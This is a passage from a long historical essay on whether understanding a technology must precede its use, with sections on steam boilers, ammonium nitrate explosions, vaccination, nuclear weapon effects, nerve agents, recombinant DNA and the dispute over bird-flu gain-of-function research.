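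Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's support for research may have mattered more than its regulation, but they do not measure this. They looked for a sudden fall in explosions from 1850, the year after the widely distributed report, and found no significant one. Knowledge that spread slowly could still have contributed to the long decline.

The Evans safety guard did badly despite strong scientific backing. It used a metal alloy that melted at a chosen temperature to warn of an overheated boiler, and it drew on work by Alexander Dallas Bache, who had led the Franklin Institute's experiments. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, found that the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of boats by 1855, although it apparently worked poorly. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and boats stopped using them by the early 1860s. Bernhardt contrasts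 the search for a single cause of explosions with the simpler approach of building stronger boilers and hiring qualified people to run them.

Inspection and testing have the clearest statistical support as causes of safer boilers, though steady mechanical improvements were also under way. Experiments on boilers and materials helped identify what inspectors should require. Thermodynamics reached its modern form too late to explain the improvement in safety before 1850, and inspectors could find weak boilers without it.

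### The explosion at Oppau

Ammonium nitrate is a good fertiliser because it supplies plants with nitrogen, but it can also explode, since it contains both a fuel and the oxygen to burn it. Chemists have known this since the nineteenth century, and armies used the compound in munitions during the First World War.

After the war, the German company BASF made fertiliser at its Oppau factory by mixing ammonium nitrate with an equal weight of ammonium sulfate, which is not explosive. The mixture set hard in storage, and workers broke it up with small explosive charges. The company had tested ten-gram samples in a lead block, measuring how much each explosion enlarged a hole in the metal. The factory's mixture enlarged the hole by only 3 cubic centimetres, compared with at least 150 for pure ammonium nitrate. BASF concluded that mixtures containing less than about 60% nitrate had little or no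 power to explode.

On 21 September 1921, a routine blast set off about a tenth of the roughly 4,500 tonnes of fertiliser in a silo at Oppau. *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster* (Kristensen, 2016) gives the official toll as 559 dead or missing and 1,977 wounded. The factory managers estimated that workers had previously carried out 20,000 to 30,000 such blasts without an accident.

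That record gave little assurance about the batch that exploded, because almost all the safe shots had been on fertiliser dried by an older method. In early 1921 the factory began to dry the fertiliser by spraying it through a nozzle, which made a lighter, more powdery product. According to ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, the company did no further tests after the change. Workers had fired another 100 to 120 shots on an early sprayed batch, but the batch that exploded was drier, and they had begun blasting it only the day before, probably with 13 shots.

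If 20,000 shots succeed under the same conditions, the chance of a disaster on each shot is below about 0.015% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 13 successes, it could still be as high as 21%. Even those 13 may not have tested the loosest material, where the fatal charges probably lay. The workers' long record was almost entirely with a different product of the same name.

The difference mattered because a shock can squeeze tiny pockets of gas in a porous material and heat them until the surrounding material reacts. Researchers developed this "hot spot" theory only in the 1940s. In the 1920s, even experts generally thought that an explosive's sensitivity depended on its chemistry and hardly at all on its physical form.

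This also hampered the investigation. British scientists tried to detonate samples from Oppau weighing up to about 100 kilograms and failed. They had packed some of the fertiliser tightly, thinking this would help it explode, but tight packing made an explosion less likely. German investigators did detonate a loosely packed mixture of the two salts, but they didn't know why loose packing mattered and supposed that the blast had stirred up the powder.

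The sprayed fertiliser may also have contained too much nitrate in places, because the two salts could separate during drying. Kristensen thinks this is likely but unproven. The company measured the moisture of the powder in the silo but not its nitrogen content, which would have revealed any excess nitrate.

Missing theory only partly explains the Oppau explosion. BASF knew that pure ammonium nitrate could explode and that a mixture containing 60% nitrate was dangerous, yet it was using explosives on a mixture containing 50%. Kristensen finds it hard to understand how anyone judged that margin safe. Two months earlier, workers at Kriewald, in what is now Poland, had used explosives to loosen a wagonload of pure ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 19 people. BASF apparently did not hear of it in time.

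The most direct remedy did not require a theory either. German authorities banned blasting in fertiliser, so workers had to break it up mechanically. In their 1923 guidance, the authorities still described the 50:50 mixture as "no explosive". According to BASF's *1921 / Explosion in Oppau*, the company stopped making the product until 1940 and then used a modified process.

Later knowledge helped with both safety and destruction. Manufacturers now put air pockets or hollow spheres into many commercial explosives to make them detonate reliably. Many farmers switched to a mixture of ammonium nitrate and limestone that was promoted as safer to handle, but Kristensen points out that it is easier to turn into a homemade bomb.

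### Texas City and Beirut

On 16 April 1947 a fire broke out in the port of Texas City on the *Grandcamp*, a ship carrying about 2,300 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The crew closed the hatches and fed steam into the hold, the usual way to smother a fire. But ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen, so cutting off the air could not put the fire out, and closing the hold trapped heat and gas. The cargo exploded. Another ship carrying the same fertiliser blew up the next day, and nearly 600 people died in all.

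By then, anyone who had read about Oppau knew that the fertiliser could explode, but experts had not agreed on the conditions under which it would. Charles Munroe, who led an American investigation after Oppau, had concluded that ammonium nitrate in wooden containers, kept away from explosives, did not count as an explosive for transport and storage. The crew and the crowd watching the fire from the dock knew even less.

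The officials responsible for the port of Beirut, by contrast, knew that the ammonium nitrate stored there was dangerous. About 2,750 tonnes of it had been in a warehouse since 2014, and customs officers had repeatedly asked judges for permission to remove it. On 4 August 2020 a fire reached it, and the explosion killed more than 200 people and injured thousands. The countermeasures were simple: selling the material, moving it or storing it safely. More research on ammonium nitrate would have done little to prevent the explosion, because officials had failed to act on the warnings they already had.

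### Vaccination without germ theory

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. Eighteenth-century doctors could already protect people by variolation, deliberately infecting them with material from a smallpox sore. This usually caused a milder illness, but it killed one or two patients in a hundred, and the others could start an outbreak.

Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, knew of the belief that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, did not catch smallpox. In 1796 he put material from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of James Phipps, an eight-year-old boy. Some weeks later he exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy did not become ill. Jenner published his findings in 1798. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch did not establish that microbes cause particular diseases until the second half of the nineteenth century, and virology and a detailed science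 of immunity came even later.

The method still saved a great many lives. In Sweden, smallpox deaths fell by roughly nine tenths between the late eighteenth century and the first half of the nineteenth. Earlier variolation and the isolation of patients may account for part of such declines, but vaccination was the main change. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

It was reasonable to use vaccination without a theory for several reasons. Milkmaids had caught cowpox for generations, so people already knew something about its effects. Doctors could vaccinate a few patients, expose them to smallpox and see within weeks whether the vaccine had worked. Unlike variolation, vaccination did not risk starting a smallpox outbreak. Going unprotected was also dangerous, because a person with an even chance of catching smallpox had about a 15% overall chance of dying from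 it.

Boilers and fertiliser lacked some of vaccination's advantages. A boiler that ran safely for a month might burst in the next, and nobody could learn from a ten-gram sample how a large heap of fertiliser would behave. One mistake with fertiliser at Oppau killed hundreds, whereas a failed vaccination usually left one patient unprotected.

Not knowing how vaccination worked still caused harm. Jenner believed one vaccination protected for life, but the protection faded, and many vaccinated adults caught smallpox in later epidemics. Doctors often passed the vaccine directly from one person's arm to another's, which could transmit other infections. In 1861, this gave dozens of children syphilis at Rivalta in Italy. Growing the vaccine on calves largely removed that danger, and doctors could make the change by observing which practice caused harm. Bacteriology later allowed a more precise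 improvement, when researchers in the 1890s showed that glycerine killed contaminating bacteria in the vaccine while leaving it effective.

The most harmful result of not knowing why vaccination worked may have been the delay in finding other vaccines. Jenner's method worked because a mild animal disease happened to resemble a deadly human one, and it gave doctors little idea how to protect people against anything else. Pasteur first used a rabies vaccine on a person in 1885, 87 years after Jenner's publication. In Mokyr's terms, vaccination had a narrow epistemic base, and for most of a century people could use the technique but hardly extend it. Waiting for germ theory before using the first vaccine would still have been disastrous, because doctors could save lives with it in the meantime.

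### What three cases cannot settle

Historians know of such cases largely because of how they turned out, so the cases are not a random sample. The Oppau plant became famous because it exploded, while a factory that changed its drying process without an accident gave people little reason to study it. People remember vaccination because it worked, but few remember the useless or harmful remedies that doctors of the same period adopted with equal confidence.

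Choosing cases because they ended in disaster can make a lack of theory look dangerous even when it makes no difference. Suppose engineers introduce 1,000 techniques, 900 of them without a good theory, and 1% of each group cause a disaster. Nine of the ten disasters will come from techniques without a good theory, although the other techniques were just as dangerous. To measure the effect of lacking a theory, a historian would also need to count the techniques that caused no disaster, and nobody has a complete list of those.

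The opposite bias is also possible, because people survived every case available for study. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay about advanced AI, says that the worst a faulty steam engine could do was kill its driver. The *Moselle* shows that this understates the harm, but engineers who heard about an explosion were still alive to build a better boiler, so their success is weak evidence about failures that cannot be undone.

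Nobody can compare American steamboats with a fleet whose builders waited for thermodynamics and a science of materials. Such a fleet might have killed fewer passengers per mile, but it would have arrived decades later, and people would have travelled by other means until then. Langlois and colleagues note that stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were probably considerably more dangerous than steamboats.

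Comparisons within a case help a little, because the state of science stays the same while something else varies. According to Invention & Technology, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters over the three decades after 1816 and only 45 in the rest of the country. Engineers in both regions had access to the same science, so at least part of the gap must come from other differences, such as the number of boats, the engines and the rivers. At Oppau, a silo next to the one that exploded held at least 7,000 tonnes of fertiliser with the same nominal composition, and none of it went off. People understood the contents of both silos equally poorly, but the harm also depended on how workers had dried and handled each batch.

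## Nuclear weapons had known physics and unknown effects

Steam boilers, fertiliser and vaccination all worked before anyone could explain them, but with nuclear weapons the theory came first. Nobody could have discovered a fission bomb by trial and error, because a piece of uranium-235 below a certain size, the critical mass, does not explode at all. People needed nuclear physics to know that a bomb was possible, which material to use and roughly how much. The same physics was much less useful for predicting what nuclear explosions would do to islands, satellites, cities and the climate.

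### From fission to the bomb

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained the result, and other physicists soon found that each split released neutrons that could split more nuclei. In September 1939 Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a theory of why the rare isotope uranium-235 splits more easily than the common uranium-238.

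In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. The real critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but their figure helped persuade the British government that a bomb was practical. The first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. The designers of the Hiroshima weapon were so confident in its physics that they never tested a complete bomb.

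Some effects were foreseeable. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that wind would carry radioactive material from an explosion and might kill people several miles away. But nobody had good figures for this when the bombs fell. In March 1947, Reines was still estimating for Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, how many bombs it would take to pollute the air (*Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*). The doses at Hiroshima are still disputed. *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*, a 2025 study, includes radioactive dust that people inhaled and estimates much higher doses than earlier work did, though it calls for more research to confirm them.

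### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Teller asked whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which was the most serious effect that anyone checked in advance. Bostrom uses the question to illustrate his type-0 vulnerability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, as preferring Nazi rule to taking that risk.

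Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. They compared the two rates as follows:

1. The reaction most to be feared was between two nitrogen nuclei, since nitrogen makes up most of the air and the other common gases release less energy.
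2. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists assumed that they fuse whenever they touch, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a deliberately high figure.
3. Hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. This was the main loss of energy, and physicists could calculate it well.
4. The losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains.
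5. Even reaching that temperature was far beyond any bomb then planned. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take the energy from splitting more than a thousand tonnes of uranium. The Nagasaki bomb split about one kilogram.

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on knowing the true rate of fusion. If nitrogen fuses less readily than the physicists assumed, the margin of safety is wider. But such a calculation covers only the processes people have thought of. The physicists accepted a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called further work highly desirable.

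They also wrote this a year after the first test. Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the time of that test, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. A calculation at the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1979 finally ruled out a spreading reaction in the air or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would take both twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

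### Xenon at Hanford

A much less dramatic effect nearly delayed the plutonium bomb. The B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*, its design power of 250 megawatts was more than a million times that of Fermi's first reactor, which had run in Chicago in December 1942.

When operators started the B Reactor at Hanford in September 1944, it ran for some hours, lost power and shut down, then later restarted on its own. The physicists worked out the cause within days. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, half of which decays in about seven hours into xenon-135, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium does. As xenon built up, it absorbed the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume.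 In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, recalls plotting the readings in the middle of the night and seeing that they followed a radioactive decay. John Wheeler suggested xenon, and Enrico Fermi calculated that more fuel would overcome it.

The reactor had room for more fuel because DuPont had built it with 2,004 fuel tubes, a third more than the 1,500 in the physicists' design. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Accounts differ on who deserves credit. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* says the physicists had chosen 1,500 tubes when uranium was very scarce, and relays a report that Fermi first suggested 2,004. A DuPont participant's account, published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, says the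 company feared the smaller reactor would not reach full power.

In either case, nobody added the tubes because of xenon. Spare capacity protects against a problem its designers have not identified, provided the problem is small enough. The failure was also mild. The reactor stopped, its operators were unharmed, and workers removed the first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day. If the unknown effect had increased the reaction, the extra fuel would have made matters worse.

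### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. Its 15-megaton yield far exceeded the prediction because the designers had discounted one isotope of lithium.

About 40% of the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb was lithium-6. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the reaction releases 4.8 MeV and produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The other 60% was lithium-7, which can also produce tritium, but that reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, so only a fast neutron can cause it. Fusion supplies plenty of fast neutrons. The lithium-7 reaction also releases a neutron, which can make more tritium or split uranium elsewhere in the bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, attributes 10 of the 15 megatons of yield to fission. In the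 discussion below his article, he doubts that the designers forgot lithium-7, and thinks they expected it to burn poorly.

The official history, Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013), suggests that this mistake did less harm than a wrong prediction of where the fallout would come from. Kunkle and Ristvet found a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave a maximum yield high enough to include 15 megatons. The designers did not expect a yield that high, but said that safety plans should allow for it. The planners expected dangerous fallout only from the stem of the mushroom cloud, but most of the radioactive material rose into the stratosphere, drifted to the north of the inhabited atolls and fell on them. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield.

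Their figures for Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 125 miles away, support the view that yield was not decisive. These are the doses from the five tests held at Bikini that spring:

| Test | Yield (megatons) | Site of explosion | Dose at Rongelap (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | Reef | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | Barge | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 | Island | 6 |
| Union | 6.9 | Barge | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | Barge | 1.7 |

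Yankee was nearly as powerful as Bravo but produced less than a hundredth of the dose. Part of the difference is that Yankee was fired from a barge and Bravo on a reef, where an explosion throws up heavy grains of coral that fall back quickly, while they are still highly radioactive. The winds also differed from test to test. The doses are estimates for somebody who stayed on the island throughout. The people of Rongelap left two days after Bravo, when they had already received part of that dose.

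The United States had an earlier chance to learn this. In November 1952 it exploded Mike, a 10.4-megaton device, on another reef in the Marshall Islands. The task force first evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, because the fallout from such a large bomb was completely unknown. Instruments there detected nothing above the natural background. Wellerstein writes that many planners wrongly concluded from the test that Mike had produced very little fallout, when most of it had blown over open sea, where nobody was measuring it. The task force did not evacuate the people of Rongelap before Bravo.

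Fallout from the Bravo test overexposed about 665 islanders, as well as American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker et al., 2007) reports 30 thyroid cancers diagnosed in examinations of 3,709 Marshall Islanders born before the test. That number alone does not show how many of the cancers fallout caused. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the outcry over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

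### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, which formed an artificial radiation belt. Physicists knew this could happen. Three small explosions in 1958, code-named Argus, had deliberately created such belts, which faded within weeks.

*United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976), a review for Los Alamos, calls the strength and long life of the radiation belt created by the Starfish nuclear test "unexpected". Its figures imply that the belt was at least a thousand times as intense as those from the earlier Argus tests. A scientist who worked on the communications satellite Telstar told Scientific American that the flow of electrons was a hundred times the predicted level. Two months before the test, President Kennedy had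 publicly dismissed concern about the natural radiation belts, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*.

The fraction of electrons trapped depended heavily on altitude. Teak, a larger explosion at 77 kilometres in 1958, had left only about one in ten million of its electrons trapped. Hoerlin's estimate for Starfish is about one in twenty. A prediction for Starfish based on Teak's fraction would have been too low by a factor of several hundred thousand.

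The electrons damaged the solar cells that powered satellites. Ariel, a joint British and American satellite, began to fail within four days, Transit 4B stopped transmitting after about three and a half weeks, and Traac lasted 34 days. Hoerlin counts three damaged satellites, while later NASA work attributes seven losses to the belt. Hoerlin also calculated that an astronaut in a low orbit a week after the test could have received about a thousand times the natural dose. On the ground, the electromagnetic pulse put out some street lights on Oahu, Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away.

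Hoerlin still thought the scientific gains outweighed the disadvantages. Researchers used the belt to study how charged particles behave around the Earth, and they learned how air circulates in the stratosphere from radioactive tracers in the weapons. This is a fair example of learning from use, although the satellites' owners had not agreed to the experiment.

### Nuclear winter

The largest effect received attention last. A nuclear attack on cities would start huge fires. If their smoke reached the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out, it might block sunlight around the world for years and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit.

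People had known since 1945 that nuclear bombs burn cities, but later tests took place over deserts, reefs and ocean, so they produced no data on smoke from a burning city. A 1975 study by the US National Academy of Sciences considered dust and ozone damage but not smoke. The question also belonged to atmospheric science, and the tools for answering it came from other research in that field, including work on volcanic dust, Martian dust storms and the asteroid thought to have killed the dinosaurs. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who were studying how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere, realised how much smoke the fires would produce.

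Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first estimates of the cooling a nuclear war could cause in December 1983, when the world had more than 50,000 nuclear warheads. In their main scenarios, wars of several thousand megatons cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal, and temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They thought that as little as 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring months of freezing weather. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or warmth from the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in 1986 and found much milder cooling.

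Later climate models have revived the more serious forecasts, partly because they include the effect of sunlight heating the smoke and lifting it higher. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* summarises results in which cooling begins within weeks, peaks two or three years after the war and affects both hemispheres. Researchers at US national laboratories dispute how severe the cooling would be. In 2018 a Los Alamos team modelled a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred small weapons, and found that most of the smoke would stay too low to cool the world for long.

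Congress requested an independent assessment, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It considers four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange, and finds major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage between the explosions and their effects. It recommends that government agencies support systematic comparisons of the models. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

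Estimates of how much a nuclear war would cool the Earth are very uncertain because they multiply four uncertain quantities: how much material burns, how much of it becomes soot, how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how strongly each tonne cools the surface. If each could be half or double its best estimate, the cooling could be anywhere from one sixteenth of the central figure to sixteen times it. Better nuclear physics would hardly narrow that range, and no government can fully test the estimate without fighting a nuclear war.

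### Haste, secrecy and the limits of theory

Wartime pressure could explain these errors better than any weakness in the theory. It does explain part of the trouble at Hanford, where the builders went from a small pilot plant to full scale because they had no time for an intermediate step. Schedules also constrained Cold War tests. The Argus explosions began four months after the decision to hold them. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in 1957 that it was regrettable that Teak could not be planned "with greater leisure". Kunkle and Ristvet note that the equipment for Bravo was ready and the winds somewhat better on 27 or 28 February, but orders from Washington forbade starting before 1 March.

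Haste does much less to explain why nuclear winter went almost unexamined for 38 years after Hiroshima. Secrecy also did some harm. It kept outside scientists from checking weapons calculations, and after Bravo the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission publicly blamed a change in the wind, an explanation the scientists at the site did not accept. But the government announced the yield, height and time of Starfish beforehand, and this openness did not lead to an accurate prediction of the test's effects. It did allow the British astronomer Bernard Lovell to object two months before the test and ask for international agreement first.

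Another explanation is that the theory covered what the builders needed to know, which was whether a device would explode. They were usually right about that. Coral dust, trapped electrons and burning cities did not affect whether it exploded, so fewer people studied them. Errors also become famous more easily than correct predictions, so the well-known cases exaggerate how often the physicists were wrong. Even so, more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to study the effects. Much of that work needed no new weapon. Ships with instruments downwind of Mike could have measured its fallout, and atmospheric scientists could have roughly estimated the smoke from burning cities well before 1983.

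A rule requiring people to understand a technology's mechanism before building it would have done little to stop the bomb. By the early 1940s, physicists understood fission well enough to satisfy most versions of the rule, and that understanding made the weapon possible. A rule that also required knowledge of effects would have been much harder to satisfy. It might have protected the people of Rongelap, but knowledge of effects can also help attackers. After the Starfish test, military planners knew that one nuclear explosion in space could disable satellites and damage electrical equipment across a wide region.

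## Knowledge of nerve agents and pathogens served attack and defence

The argument for developing understanding first assumes that knowledge adds more to safety than to danger. That assumption is most doubtful in chemistry and biology, because doctors and attackers may both want to know how a poison kills or what makes a virus spread.

### Nerve agents and their antidotes

Nerve agents are organophosphates, a large family of phosphorus compounds that chemists first made in the nineteenth century. According to *Enzymatic Bioremediation of Organophosphate Compounds*, Willy Lange and his student Gerda von Krueger described the compounds' effects on the nervous system in 1932. The first nerve agent to become a weapon was discovered during a search for insecticides. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was exposed to a spilled drop of a new compound.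 His pupils contracted, his head ached and he had trouble breathing. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors* reports that a 1935 decree obliged the company to report the discovery to the German War Office. The compound became the weapon tabun, and German chemists later found sarin in 1938 and soman in 1944.

Germany manufactured tabun and sarin but did not use them in the war. One reason historians give is that Hitler's advisers wrongly believed the Allies had nerve agents too.

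Schrader could tell that tabun was poisonous but did not know why. Physiologists worked out the reason during the war. Nerves make a muscle contract by releasing the chemical acetylcholine, and an enzyme then breaks it down so that the muscle can relax. A nerve agent blocks the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up. The victim convulses, then becomes paralysed and stops breathing.

This knowledge led to better treatment. Doctors already had atropine, a plant drug that counteracts some of the effects of too much acetylcholine but leaves the enzyme blocked. In the 1950s the biochemist Irwin Wilson showed that certain compounds could make the enzyme work again. According to *FDA-Approved Oximes and Their Significance in Medicinal Chemistry*, Grob and colleagues reported in 1958 that one of these compounds, pralidoxime, could be a useful addition to atropine. That was 22 years after Schrader's accident.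 Researchers probably wouldn't have looked for such a drug without knowing about the enzyme.

Weapon designers could manage with less theory, since animal tests show how toxic a compound is even when no one knows why. In the early 1950s chemists at the British company ICI, who were also looking for pesticides, found another group of organophosphates. One of them, amiton, was too poisonous to keep on the market. British government scientists studied related compounds as weapons, and the United States chose the most promising, VX, and began producing it on a large scale in 1961, according to *Computational enzymology for degradation of chemical warfare agents*. VX is more toxic than sarin and stays dangerous for longer.

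In these decades, knowing how the poison worked probably did more for defence than for attack. It also had a peaceful use, because drugs that partly block the same enzyme can ease the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. But defenders could lose their advantage, because an army with good antidotes can use nerve agents at less risk to its own soldiers, and chemists who know how an antidote works also know what a new weapon would have to overcome.

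Antidotes only help people who get them in time. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, probably including nerve agents, and few of the victims had any chance of treatment. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, nearby hospitals had antidotes. Of the more than 5,000 people who sought help, more than a dozen died, though the cult had also released much less poison than the Iraqi forces had. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has probably reduced the danger more than any drug. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

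### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a practical way to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Many laboratories could now make it.

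In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Nobody knew whether either was dangerous. Researchers appear to have complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. They wanted sealed rooms, filtered air, and weakened bacterial strains that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976.

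Researchers then tested these fears. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory at NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Biologists had also discovered in 1977 that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they were less likely than people had supposed to make a working animal protein by accident.

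NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. It did so partly because of the evidence, but also because the technique had become valuable (bacteria with a human gene were producing insulin by 1978) and scientists had lobbied hard against stricter laws.

Asilomar fits neither policy neatly. The moratorium was a pause of about seven months to decide on precautions, and it produced almost no new data. Most of the understanding came afterwards, from working with recombinant organisms. But researchers held back the worrying experiments until they had containment and weakened strains, rather than simply building and seeing what happened. They put countermeasures before capability, and knowledge of effects before wide use.

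Some participants later thought the effort unnecessary, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret signing it. The good safety record since then doesn't show whether the precautions prevented an accident or there was never much danger. Nobody could have known at the time how much danger there was, and finding out was worth a delay of only a few months.

The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a large secret weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972, and its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Evidence that laboratory *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic by accident did not reduce the risk that someone would use genetic engineering to cause one deliberately.

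NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but have lighter requirements for low-risk research.

### The dispute over bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though doctors had probably missed mild cases. It rarely spread between people. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

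Supporters said the experiments answered an important question, because some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals. If it could, governments had more reason to stockpile vaccines. Laboratories could also watch for the same genetic changes in wild and farmed birds and get some warning of a pandemic.

Critics feared that the virus would escape or that somebody would use the published papers to make it. They also doubted the benefits, because many countries tested few birds and took months to analyse the samples, and a wild virus might become transmissible through different changes. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that researchers should use safer methods where these could answer the same question.

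A US advisory board first asked the teams to leave out important details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it supported publishing both, though the vote on Fouchier's was 12 to 6. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such work for what was meant to be 60 days, but they waited a year and resumed in January 2013. The next month, the US government set out new rules for work on certain pathogens. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell connects these rules to the controversy.

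The second pause followed laboratory accidents in 2014. Workers at one US government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and another laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS that might make those viruses more dangerous to mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such projects.

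The two sides estimated the risk very differently. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that a year of this work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance. Fouchier replied that the calculation relied on accidents in ordinary high-containment laboratories, and that the extra precautions in his own made the risk far smaller. He may be right about his own laboratory, but if many others took up the work, the overall risk would depend more on the average laboratory's precautions than on those of the best.

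The danger of an escape is real. In 1977, an H1N1 flu virus that had disappeared in the 1950s came back almost unchanged and spread around the world. Most researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of Covid is still disputed, so Covid is poor evidence for either side.

Gain-of-function research has real benefits, but they are hard to measure. When H5N1 appeared in American dairy cattle in 2024, scientists checked the virus's genes for mutations that earlier laboratory studies had linked to infection in mammals. Knowledge of these mutations came partly from gain-of-function research, but also from infected animals and safer experiments. Nobody has shown how many lives the extra warning from gain-of-function research would save in a pandemic.

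### US policy in 2026

President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. They missed his deadlines, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* appeared in July 2026. It replaced rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition of such research.

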